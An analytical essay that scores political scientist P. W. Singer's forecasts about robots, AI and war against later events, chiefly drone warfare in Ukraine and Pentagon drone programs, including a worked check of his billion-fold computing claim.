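# P. W. Singer's forecasts on robots, AI and war, and how they turned out

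## Singer's three books and how to score their forecasts

Peter Warren Singer (born 1974) is an American political scientist who writes about war and new technology. He made his career at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he became the youngest senior fellow in its history. He is now a strategist at New America, another Washington think tank, and teaches at Arizona State University. He also founded and manages a company called Useful Fiction, and he writes often for Defense One, a news site on the American military, lately mostly about Chinese technology. Singer's *Full Site Text*, a June 2026 copy of his website, quotes the Wall Street Journal calling him "the premier futurist in the national-security environment". That reputation goes back to two early books, on private military companies and on child soldiers. Other scholars had dismissed both subjects, and a Harvard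 professor told him she did not believe child soldiers existed.

His forecasts about robots, AI and war come mostly from three later books. *Wired for War* (2009) is nonfiction and draws on four years of research and on interviews with roboticists, drone pilots, generals and Iraqi insurgents. Singer argues that robots differ from earlier weapons because they change who does the fighting, and so end a human monopoly on war. The first part describes prototypes and the machines then used in Iraq and Afghanistan. The second covers law, politics, terrorism and the experience of soldiers. In a 2009 review for American Scientist, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson much preferred the later chapters and compared Singer in the early ones to a "curbside barker" for military robotics.

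Singer wrote the novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) with August Cole, a former defense reporter for the Wall Street Journal. In it, China, under a junta of officers and tycoons, joins Russia in a surprise attack on American forces in the Pacific. The attackers knock out satellites, cripple F-35 fighters through their Chinese-made microchips and occupy Hawaii. The Americans fight back with drones, insurgents and old warships from the reserve fleet. The CIA's *Review Ghost Fleet* counted nearly 400 endnotes in the novel, which is rare for a thriller.

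*Burn-In* (2020), also written with Cole, is set in the United States, in a future Washington. An FBI agent, Lara Keegan, field-tests a police robot while she hunts a terrorist who turns the city's own technology against it. AI and robotics have left millions of people in the country angry and afraid of losing their place in society.

Singer and Cole call this mixture useful fiction, or FICINT, short for fictional intelligence. The stories are built on documented research and meant to inform planning. In *Useful Fiction* (2022), an interview with the technology analyst Evan Anderson, Singer compared science fiction to a milkshake, a strategy paper to kale, and useful fiction to a smoothie that gets people to consume kale they would otherwise leave. For *Ghost Fleet*, he and Cole followed what they call the "rule of the real", including only technologies that were already in use or at the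 prototype stage and documenting them in the endnotes.

They also sell the method. By October 2022 the company had signed its 39th contract, and its clients included NATO, the British, Canadian and Australian governments and US Special Operations Command. Three years later Singer and Cole (2025) put the number of partners at over 60 in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* and announced a book-length novel for the Army, *Task Force Talon*. They also turned one client's dry 21-page report on education reform into a story that had 15,000 readers. For a business nervous about moving its data to the cloud, they imagined a chief executive flying coach to testify before Congress after the move had failed.

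Singer says openly that such stories are meant to make people act, and that a frightening scenario should leave the reader asking how to prevent it. This makes the forecasts harder to score, because a successful warning prevents the event it predicts. The business also gives both authors a commercial interest in having been right.

### From statement to verdict

To score a forecast, the scorer first finds Singer's original wording in a dated source, because people tend to remember forecasts as better than they were. The scorer then classifies it as an own forecast, which Singer makes in his own voice, or a relayed forecast, which comes from an officer, scientist or agency he quotes. Before looking at the outcome, the scorer sets the date by which the event should happen and the measure that would show it.

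Each claim then gets one of five verdicts. It is right if what Singer predicted happened on time and at the scale he gave, and partly right if a substantial part of it did. It is wrong if the date has passed and the prediction has not come true, and not yet due if the date has not arrived. It cannot be scored if the wording is too vague to check.

The second step is the hardest. In *Wired for War*, Singer reports a research group's forecast that the world would have 55.5 million personal robots by 2010, up from 4.1 million at the end of 2007, and an industry leader's guess that a tenth of Americans would have a robot at home by 2014. Reporting these forecasts doesn't mean he endorsed them, but he chose to include them, and they gave readers some reason to expect a robot boom. Forecasts he relays from others should therefore be counted separately from his own.

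Singer sometimes adds his own forecast to one he quotes. In his talk *Wired for War* at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, on February 11, 2009, he cited an Air Force general who thought the next conflict might involve tens of thousands of robots. Singer added that these robots would be far more capable than those of 2009. Only the claim about capability counts as Singer's own forecast, since he was relaying the general's number.

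Novels need a different scoring rule because their plots are not forecasts. It should not count against Singer, for example, that China has not occupied Hawaii, as it does in *Ghost Fleet*. A 2015 review in Small Wars Journal opens with the authors' insistence that the book is fiction and not prediction. Plots also need things to fail at particular moments, and one reader complained beneath the review that technology in the novel works when the authors want it to and fails when they don't.

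But the disclaimer does not cover everything in the novels. On his website Singer promises that every trend and technology in *Ghost Fleet* "is real, or could be soon", and that *Burn-In* draws on research into how politics, the economy and family life "will soon be transformed". These are claims about the future, so the trends and technologies that the authors document count as forecasts, as does anything they affirm outside the novels. The events of the story do not count. Singer told Anderson in 2022 that *Burn-In* takes place about 15 years ahead, so much of it is not yet due.

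Many of his other claims have no date. When he discussed armed robots that choose their own targets at the Carnegie Council, he said only, "It is coming." An undated claim counts as right if it has come true by late 2026. Otherwise it cannot be scored, because it could still come true. This rule favors Singer, since his undated claims can never be marked wrong, but inventing deadlines for him would be worse.

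Singer's forecasts can't be scored for calibration, a standard test of whether events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. The test requires probabilities, but Singer gave few, and a phrase like "it is coming" can't be converted into a percentage.

### Hits without misses

Singer and Cole keep their own record of news that resembles something in the novel. They call these matches "Ghost Fleet moments" and post them under the hashtag #ghostfleet. Singer told Anderson that this happened "almost daily". They don't keep a similar record of misses. A novel with hundreds of documented details will resemble something in the news most weeks, whether its authors' foresight is good or bad, so a count of successes means little without a count of the claims that failed.

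In 2025 the defense magazine War on the Rocks asked Singer and Cole which predictions had proved most prescient and which had not developed as the novel anticipated. They replied with hits, including closer military ties between China and Russia and an eccentric, space-obsessed billionaire who inserts himself into national security. They also named information warfare as a subject they had lacked room for, but they named no misses.

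Some of the hits are weaker than they look. The Washington Examiner's *Author's fiction on future war gets real fast* (2015), which appeared the week the novel was published, reported that the book's opening scene had already come true when a Chinese officer warned off an American P-8 patrol plane. The warning came a little more than a month earlier, before most readers could have seen the book. The authors had presumably written the scene by then, but a forecast published after the event earns no credit.

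Other forecasts came true because of the novel. Singer himself counts the Navy's $3.6 billion "ghost fleet" ship program among these. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* reports that Singer and his co-author also credit the book with prompting three government investigations into military vulnerabilities. Such influence may be worth more to a client than foresight, but a program taking its name from a book is not evidence of foresight.

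Singer judged other people's predictions just as loosely. When a member of the Carnegie Council audience asked how wars between robot-owning countries would play out, Singer answered that he was "really loath to go into long-term projections", because people do them badly. He said governments do them worst and science fiction does them best, citing H. G. Wells, who had imagined atomic bombs and superhighways. *Wired for War* gives this argument a whole chapter, which Gusterson, in American Scientist, called "dubious". Wells's hits are easy to remember, but a fair comparison would also count the science fiction predictions that failed.

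Readers can just as easily credit Singer with predicting what he was only describing. At the end of the same talk, he warned his listeners that almost every example he had given them "was something that has already happened". *Wired for War* and *Ghost Fleet* both keep to machines in use or at the prototype stage, so the appearance of an armed drone in either book is not a prediction. A scorer can test what the books say about how many of these machines there would be, how soon, who would have them and what effect they would have.

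### A worked example: the billion-fold claim

Singer was reluctant to make long-term projections, but he repeated one very often. At the Carnegie Council he cited Moore's law, the observation that chip makers keep packing more computing power into each microchip, and said that this power doubles every two years. He concluded that the computing power of military robots would grow a billion-fold within 25 years. He wanted the figure taken at face value: "literally take the power of your iPhone and multiply it times a billion."

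This forecast is unusually well suited to scoring because Singer makes it in his own voice and gives a date (2034), a number and a measure, the computing power of a single machine.

But his arithmetic is wrong. If computing power doubles every two years, as he assumes, it grows about 5,800-fold in 25 years, so his billion-fold figure is some 170,000 times too large. A billion-fold gain takes about 30 doublings, or 60 years at that rate. Reaching it in 25 years would require a doubling every ten months.

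He repeated the claim in several forms. In his TED talk that month, according to a transcript on DefenceTalk, he made the softer claim that robots would be "close to a billion times more powerful" if Moore's law holds. By September he was using a literal billion again, when Jordan (2009), in *Predators?*, reported him telling an Air Force Association audience to multiply the power of a Predator drone by "1 with nine zeros behind it". In a television interview excerpted in Brookings' *Rise of the Machines*, he used a doubling time of about 18 months, which yields roughly a 100,000-fold increase, still far short of a billion. At the Naval Postgraduate School he said only that computing power would "soon" be "billions of times" greater, which cannot be scored.

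The inventor Ray Kurzweil had published the same total a year earlier. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he predicted that the computing available for the same cost would increase a billion-fold over 25 years. He explained his calculation in *Kurzweil, Ray*, on the management writer Tom Peters's website. He assumed a doubling every year, which gives a thousand-fold increase in ten years and a billion-fold increase in 30, and then cut the 30 years to 25 because he expected the doubling to speed up. It is unknown whether Singer took the number from Kurzweil, but he paired it with a doubling time twice as long as Kurzweil's.

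The claim was therefore already wrong about what Moore's law implies when he made it. It can't yet be scored as a forecast about the machines of 2034, but it looks unlikely to come true. A device on course for a billion-fold gain by then would now have to be about 2.5 million times as powerful as its ancestor of February 2009, while doubling every two years gives about 480 times.

Singer would have been right, with a decade to spare, if the measure were the computing that companies use to train leading AI models. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, shows this computing growing fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate a billion-fold increase takes about 13 years. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 4.4-fold growth a year from 2010 to 2024, which also comes to about a billion-fold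 over the 14 years.

| Measure and rate of growth | Gain over 25 years | Time to a billion-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, doubling every two years (Singer) | about 5,800-fold | 60 years |
| Computing power, doubling every 18 months (Brookings) | about 100,000-fold | 45 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, up 49% a year (Epoch AI) | about 21,000-fold | 52 years |
| Computing used to train leading AI models, five-fold a year (Epoch AI) | about 300 million billion-fold | 13 years |

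The verdict doesn't change, because Singer was talking about an iPhone and a Predator drone. Companies train leading AI models on huge numbers of chips in data centers, and most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar improves by only 49%. Drones may well benefit from software trained in these data centers, so training compute has some bearing on what robots can do. But a defender of Singer would be choosing that measure in 2026, knowing the result, when Singer had already chosen a different one.

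## "Wired for War" scored against the war in Ukraine

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, 13 years after Singer published *Wired for War*. Both armies have since used robots on a far larger scale than in any earlier war. The war therefore tests his forecasts about how many robots armies would use and who would decide when the robots fire.

### Numbers and prices

In 2009, Singer quoted an Air Force general who thought it reasonable to expect "future conflicts involving tens of thousands" of robots. By Singer's count, the American inventory at the end of 2008 was 5,331 drones and about 12,000 ground robots.

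Ukraine has far exceeded the general's figure. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a paper for the Australian Army, reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV ("first-person view") drones a year. FPV drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera, usually straight into the target. The paper gives the increase as "900 per cent", but it was 900-fold. A 900 per cent increase would have brought output to only 50,000.

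A year's output of expendable drones is hard to compare with a standing inventory, because an FPV drone usually flies one attack and an American Predator flew many missions. Consumption is easier to interpret. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, so in a typical day they used more than the whole American military had owned in 2008. The general's forecast, which Singer relayed, was right but far too low. Singer overstated it once, at the Carnegie Council, when he changed the general's "future conflicts" to "the next conflict", but the 2011 war in Libya involved nothing on that scale.

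In the same talk Singer said that for about $1,000 anyone could build a drone much like the Raven, a small scouting plane that American soldiers launched by hand. He was describing 2009, but he concluded more broadly that such weapons don't require a huge industrial complex, so many more people would get them. That claim is partly right. The 500 Ukrainian companies support it, and so do drone prices. Ukraine allocated around 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, or about 3,300 euros each across all types. But Molloy found that Ukrainian manufacturers still depend almost entirely on China for magnets, motors and processors, so they do need a huge industrial complex, even though it is in another country. Singer had anticipated this problem, since he also asked what it would mean to use robot soldiers "whose hardware is increasingly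 made in China".

Singer came close to predicting the FPV drone. In August 2009 he told the story of an American soldier in Iraq who was flying an unarmed Raven drone when he spotted an insurgent planting a bomb. His officer couldn't make the man out on the screen, so the soldier circled closer and closer, lost patience and flew the drone into the insurgent's chest. Ukrainian and Russian pilots now do this every day with drones that carry explosives. Singer, however, compared the episode to First World War pilots throwing grenades from observation planes, a stopgap before proper combat aircraft. His article also mentioned stealthy jets, a giant solar-powered glider and blimps, but not a cheap drone built to crash.

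Singer's own forecast of air combat between robots did better. "Drone vs. drone is the step that follows in air warfare," he wrote in the same article, citing an $11 million Pentagon project for a stealthy drone that would loiter until it saw an enemy drone and then dive. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and by early 2026 its forces were receiving about 1,500 a day. An interceptor costs between $1,000 and $5,000, while an air defense missile can cost millions. One Ukrainian brigade that specializes in drone interception says interceptors account for a third of all Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine. Singer's forecast was right, though the interceptors are much cruder than the drone he described.

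### Why Singer expected people to leave the loop

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each shot. In 2009, officers and officials often said that armed robots would always have a human in the loop. Singer (2009) argued in *In the Loop?* that they were fooling themselves.

Singer began with the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which defends against missiles and aircraft, can run in four modes. It was in the least autonomous one, in which the crew and the computer judge together what to shoot. The airliner was holding a steady course and broadcasting a civilian signal, but the computer marked it with an icon that made it look like an Iranian F-14 fighter, a plane half the size. None of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged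 the icon, and they authorized the system to fire. Singer concluded that the human in the loop often has only a veto, and that people hesitate to use it against a computer they think is smarter and faster.

He then described several pressures that would push people further out of the loop, one of which was manpower. Robots save personnel only if each operator can run several of them, but Singer cited research in which operators' performance fell by half on average when they handled two drones instead of one. He reasoned that robots would therefore have to do more for themselves.

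Ukraine ought to feel this pressure more than any other country, because it is short of soldiers and Russia is not. So far it has mostly relied on more human operators. Ground robots there do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), because operators still steer them. The benefit is that the operator survives when a robot is destroyed. Ukraine has created new military specialties for drone operators and a separate branch of its armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, to employ them. Singer was probably right that people control many robots badly, but this hasn't yet led to the autonomy he expected.

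Singer's forecast about the radio link held up better. He argued that if a robot needs permission to fire, an enemy can stop it from firing by cutting the connection, so officers will want some backup for a machine that is "fighting blind". Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's drones, blocking the radio link to the operator, and developers responded much as Singer had expected. They added terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one that a person has already picked. Some developers also built drones that can choose targets themselves. Singer wrote in *The AI revolution is already here* (Defense One, 2024) that Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter can find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military objects on its own. Its makers designed it for areas where jamming stops other drones.

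Singer was right that enemies would attack the link between drone and operator, but wrong to treat autonomy as the only answer. In March 2024 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov identified Russian FPV drones that unspooled a hair-thin fiber-optic cable as they flew. Jamming has no effect on a signal inside a cable. Ukrainian forces had their own version a week later, Molloy writes, and the usual range of 15 to 25 kilometers in January 2026 has since grown, in some reported cases, to 40 or 50. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, and the line snags on trees, so drones slow down over woodland and soldiers bring them down with shotguns. But the pilot keeps control all the way to the target, even down a hallway or into a basement where a radio signal would fail.

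Singer also pointed to speed. An automatic gun system in Iraq and Afghanistan was already shooting down rockets and mortar rounds without a human command, because no person could have reacted in time. He thought the same logic would justify letting robots return fire at snipers. In Ukraine, the evidence from air defense is mixed. Radar data can trigger an automated or semi-automated launch of interceptor drones, but pilots then fly them to the target, in some cases from hundreds of kilometers away. One soldier told Molloy that all the producers were working on fully autonomous interceptors, "but they are not there yet". A person can still chase a slow propeller-driven attack drone, but Russia now also sends jet-powered ones, whose speed may prove Singer right.

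His last argument was that each exception makes the next one easier, because people come to trust machines that perform reliably. Terminal guidance looks like an example. It first helped a drone finish an attack that its pilot had already chosen, and now similar software helps find the target. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, quotes praise for software that detects a target from a kilometer away and puts a box around it when the pilot may not have seen it. A pilot who approves a strike this way is in much the same position as the Vincennes crew, who could overrule the computer but had little except its judgment to base that decision on.

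In 2009 Singer wrote that machine judgment had trumped human decisions, but his 2024 article put more emphasis on human choice. Discussing Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, he insisted that people, not the software, had chosen to tolerate its reported 10% error rate.

### Who picks the targets

Singer concluded from these pressures that "autonomous armed robots are coming to war". An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. He gave no date, but by 2024 he believed they had arrived, and wrote that robotic systems "have been set free".

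Most later accounts are more cautious. The Decoder's April 2026 article *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that humans in Ukraine still make all attack decisions. One of Molloy's interviewees agreed and pointed to substantial legal barriers. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be operating within a few years.

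The newest reports suggest that Russia is moving quickly. On December 2, 2026, it struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and Kryzhanivska reported three days later that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These designs run on small computers that cost about $100. The drones that struck Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets, since guidance and target selection are different tasks. None of these writers estimates the share of strikes in which software chooses the target, so it is still unknown how common autonomy has become.

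FPV drones hit their targets 10 to 20% of the time without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% of the time with it, according to The Decoder. If those rates hold generally, an army could get the same number of hits with less than a third of the drones. That is a strong reason to automate the flight to the target, but a much weaker reason to automate the choice of target, because a drone can achieve the higher hit rate with a person still making that choice.

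Singer's forecast is partly right. Weapons that can choose their own targets have reached the front, but by most accounts people still choose the targets.

### Robot infantry and mixed teams

Of the dated forecasts Singer relayed, the one he found most telling came from the US military's Joint Forces Command, which suggested in 2005 that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. The report's subtitle, "Taking the Human Out of the Loop", leaves little doubt about what the command meant by autonomous. By 2025 robots were the norm in Ukraine but autonomous ones were not, so the forecast was wrong. In *Robots at War*, Singer quotes a looser version from the command's plans for 2025, which described a "largely robotic" force whose machines would have "some level of autonomy". That describes parts of the Ukrainian front fairly well, but the command was planning for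 American forces.

In 2004 researchers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked military officers and robotics scientists when humanoid robots would start to serve as infantry. The officers' average answer was 2025 and the scientists' was 2020. Both were wrong, as the ground robots that fight in Ukraine are small wheeled and tracked vehicles steered by people. Robert Finkelstein, an engineer who helped conduct the survey, considered these answers highly optimistic and did not expect robots to be as capable as human soldiers until 2035, a date still to come. Singer warned that the numbers "could prove to be way off", but he also used them to suggest that robots might replace the ordinary soldier before many people had paid off their mortgages.

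The officers also predicted that robots would take over mine clearance first, then reconnaissance, artillery spotting, logistics and infantry. In Ukraine, drones have largely taken over reconnaissance and spotting, and ground robots handle roughly 80% of front-line logistics, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). But the officers placed air defense among the last jobs robots would take over. Singer called this odd at the time because air defense was already partly automated, and the interceptor drones have proved him right.

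Singer's own forecast was more modest than the survey's. He thought robots would work in teams with human soldiers, and he quoted Bart Everett, a Navy robotics pioneer, who compared the future partnership to that of a police dog and its handler. Everett's program aimed to create such teams within 10 to 20 years.

Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with robots in place of infantry. It used "dozens of units" of equipment, including exploding FPV drones and ground vehicles with machine guns, according to Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. About 50 aerial drones took part. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* reports that soldiers then went in to secure the position and found Russian bodies.

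An interviewer who raised the battle with Singer in 2026 wrongly placed it in May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) records that the brigade's spokesman announced it on December 20, 2024. The brigade dates the operation to the beginning of that month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones*. Planning began in July 2024, according to Red Diamond (2025), a US Army newsletter.

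Robots have since done more. In the summer of 2025, a machine-gun robot worth between $10,000 and $30,000 defended an intersection for 45 days. Drones overhead watched for Russian movement and alerted the robot's remote operator. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry and that the Russians had surrendered. Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026.

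Singer was right to expect mixed teams of humans and robots instead of robot armies. Everett forecast robots that would work like police dogs, and the robots in Ukraine do not yet work that way. A police dog acts on a short command and works out the rest, while these robots mostly need someone at the controls. Everett's forecast is not yet due, since the 20 years he gave it run until about 2029.

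### Is it a revolution?

Singer made two claims in early 2009 that are hard to reconcile. In January he compared robots to the new machines of the First World War, such as the tank and the airplane, which proved useful but "did not really change the fundamentals of the war". In February he told the Carnegie Council that robots might be a bigger change than the atomic bomb, because "humankind's 5,000-year-old monopoly on the fighting of wars" was breaking down. The claims are consistent only if the first is about early robots and the second about later ones.

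In February 2023, in Defense One's *One Year In*, Singer complained that a leading academic journal had published an article playing down drones in conventional war just as the fighting began, and he declared the debate "now over". He compared Ukraine to the Spanish Civil War, where armies tried out the methods that Germany would soon use to overrun much of Europe. A year later he mocked the argument over whether the change was evolutionary or revolutionary as scholastic hair-splitting, and said the answer depends on what one chooses to look at. He is less detached in *The future of war* (Singer and Tavberidze, 2026), which returns to the Spanish comparison. He calls the combination of tanks, aircraft and radio "a game-changer" and says that drones, AI and networks are now coming together in the same way. He adds that these technologies cause roughly 80% of casualties, perhaps more.

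That figure is sound. Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine's Drone War* gives 70 to 80% for both armies in 2025. Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports a higher number from Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, but he was counting strikes, and many strikes hurt no one. The historical comparison is weaker evidence. The Spanish Civil War matters to historians because of the war that followed it, and the tanks of 1916 matter because of those used in 1940. Each time Singer uses such a parallel, he places the decisive change in a later war, so nothing that happens in Ukraine can count against his forecast.

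Sceptics point to what has stayed the same. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), Anthony King, a British scholar of war, argues that AI mainly helps people in armed forces process information and is unlikely to replace them. Much of the fighting in Ukraine supports this view. Drones cannot occupy ground, and Molloy treats them as one more tool alongside artillery, armor and infantry. In November 2025 a Russian column advanced on Pokrovsk under fog that blinded Ukraine's drones, which would normally have destroyed it. Kasapoğlu sees more change, describing a strip about six miles deep on either side of the line where drones attack anything that moves. Even so, he finds that uncrewed systems do not replace soldiers, and that Ukraine relies on these systems partly because it lacks artillery and men.

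On the evidence so far, robots have changed how soldiers fight and die in Ukraine far more than who does the fighting. Singer expected the human monopoly on fighting to break down "in our lifetime", so his forecast is not yet due. Soldiers can now take a trench without entering it until the shooting is over, but they still steer the machines. Molloy calls the drone operator the most valuable asset on the battlefield and the enemy's number one target.

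## "Wired for War" and "Ghost Fleet" scored against what the Pentagon did

Singer's forecasts about the American military are easier to date than his forecasts about war in general, because in 2009 he took many of them from official plans. The biggest plan was the Army's Future Combat Systems, a $230 billion program to build new brigades around a shared network. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) "Spin-Outs" and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2009) counted 14 crewed and uncrewed systems in the program, and RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* calls it the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had planned. Singer reported in early 2009 that the Army expected to be ready to form the brigades by 2015. Each brigade would have 330 uncrewed vehicles, 300 crewed ones and more than 100 drones.

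The program ended soon after his article appeared. Budget proposals of April 6, 2009 signaled its end, and a memorandum of June 23 cancelled it, according to Shephard Media's *Army cancels FCS program; transitions to broader networking effort*. The Pentagon told the Army to pass the first equipment on to seven infantry brigades, IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated* reported, but the Army soon dropped much of that too. It gave up a small scout drone in February 2010 and an armed robotic vehicle in July 2011. The forecast Singer relayed, of robot-heavy brigades by 2015, was wrong.

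In August 2009 Singer described the rest of the next wave, which had mixed fortunes.

| Machine | What Singer wrote in 2009 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-47 carrier drone | Carrier trials would start in 2011 | First carrier launch and landing in 2013; the Navy chose a tanker drone instead in 2016 | Partly right |
| MAARS armed ground robot | It was replacing SWORDS, an earlier armed robot | Marines were still experimenting with it in 2016, and no service made it standard equipment | Wrong |
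| Raytheon radar blimps | The company would build 12 for the Army | One broke loose in Maryland in October 2015 and drifted into Pennsylvania; the Army then ended the program | Wrong |
| Lockheed Martin's High Altitude Airship | It could stay "parked" in the air for weeks, months or years | A smaller test version came down on its first flight in July 2011; the full-size airship never flew | Wrong |
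| Predator drone as a fighter | Its maker's chief executive promised "MiG kills" soon | The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018 without one | Wrong (relayed) |
| Fire Scout robotic helicopter | The Navy planned to put it on many of its ships | It served on some ships, and the Navy gave it up in 2024 | Partly right (relayed) |
| Reaper drone | It was the Predator's successor, with 28 in service | The Air Force bought more than 300 | Right |

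The X-47 landed on a carrier, which was the hard part, but the Navy then decided that it would rather have a robotic tanker to refuel its crewed jets. The Fire Scout program ended more slowly. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, traces the helicopter's later, larger version in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Steckler writes that the Navy signed the contract in 2012 and the helicopter flew a year later, but testing kept it out of operations until 2019. Accidents then grounded the fleet for months in 2020.

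A procurement plan mostly shows what a service hopes to get money for, and a new budget, a crash or a change of leadership can end it. Those who explain the plan to a visiting author are often also selling it. Singer knew this, since he quoted a roboticist on how scientists and companies overstate new technologies so that governments will buy them. In their plans, services also favor machines that fit the forces they already have. A robotic fighter or helicopter has an obvious place in an air force or a navy, but no Pentagon office existed to request a cheap drone built to crash.

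The same caution applies to current plans. The Air Force wants 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). These uncrewed jets are meant to accompany crewed fighters and would take over part of the fighter pilot's job, more than 20 years after Singer described prototypes designed to do all of it.

### Losing a head start

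Singer made his best forecast about the Pentagon, one that didn't come from a plan, at the Carnegie Council in February 2009, when he said there was no "permanent first-mover advantage" in technology. He asked how many people in the room still used Wang computers, and recalled that the British and French were the first to use tanks but the Germans worked out how to use them better. The United States was ahead in military robotics, he said, but 43 other countries were working on it, including Russia, China, Pakistan and Iran.

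Seventeen years later, the United States has an attack drone, LUCAS, reverse-engineered from the Shahed, the Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. On December 3, 2025, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced its first squadron of such drones, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). Chinese companies hold 90% of the American market for commercial drones. In early 2026, a Ukrainian manufacturer and its British partner won a Pentagon contest for small attack drones with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

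Ukraine has had trouble keeping its lead in drones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that Ukraine had consistently been first to find new ways of using them, but that Russia had scaled up production in a way Ukraine could not match (CNAS, 2024). Scharre (2026) extends the argument to the United States, saying that it once had long leads in stealth and precision weapons but will not have one in drones or AI.

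Singer's forecast was right. Almost no lead is permanent, so the forecast is hard to get wrong as a general law, but he also applied it to a particular country while it was well ahead.

The Army had a good chance to keep its lead. In 2006 an aviation brigade in Iraq paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander told Steckler that the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army then spent a decade trying to make an aging drone, the Shadow, scout for Apache pilots. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could handle, so some units left it behind when they deployed. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center dismissed calls for more drones, saying the Army already had more than anybody else in the world.

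Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Several of them hampered Replicator, a program the Biden administration launched in 2023 to deliver "multiple thousands" of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so the services controlled the money and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and warhead.

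Its successor, the Drone Dominance Program, buys small attack drones through a series of contests. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones from it by 2027. Ukraine used about that many every month in 2025. Harper puts the first order at about 30,000, but Roblin (2026) found, in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, that the program's own tracking site listed 22,320 on August 25, 2026. Companies had delivered 13,440, about two days' supply at Ukraine's rate. The whole order was due within four and a half months, but after more than five, only three of the 11 companies had finished delivering.

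Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China, as American law requires them to be. The program's designers knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade suppliers to expand. The program has made some progress. In the first contest only 24% of the drones flew 10 kilometers, while in the second all 11 models that attempted long distance reached 15 kilometers. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more drones.

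In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that one office had sent Central Command more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems that year. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that over 24,000 of these were defenses against drones and only about 1,300 were attack drones.

LUCAS shows that the Pentagon can move quickly. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees, yet the drone was in combat less than a year after the company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025. Steckler expects a war for survival to remove most of the obstacles. Ukraine cut its approval time for new drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks, and a soldier there told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." But a country at war can't force its enemy to keep supplying parts, and Steckler doubts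 that the United States could build a new supply chain after the fighting had begun.

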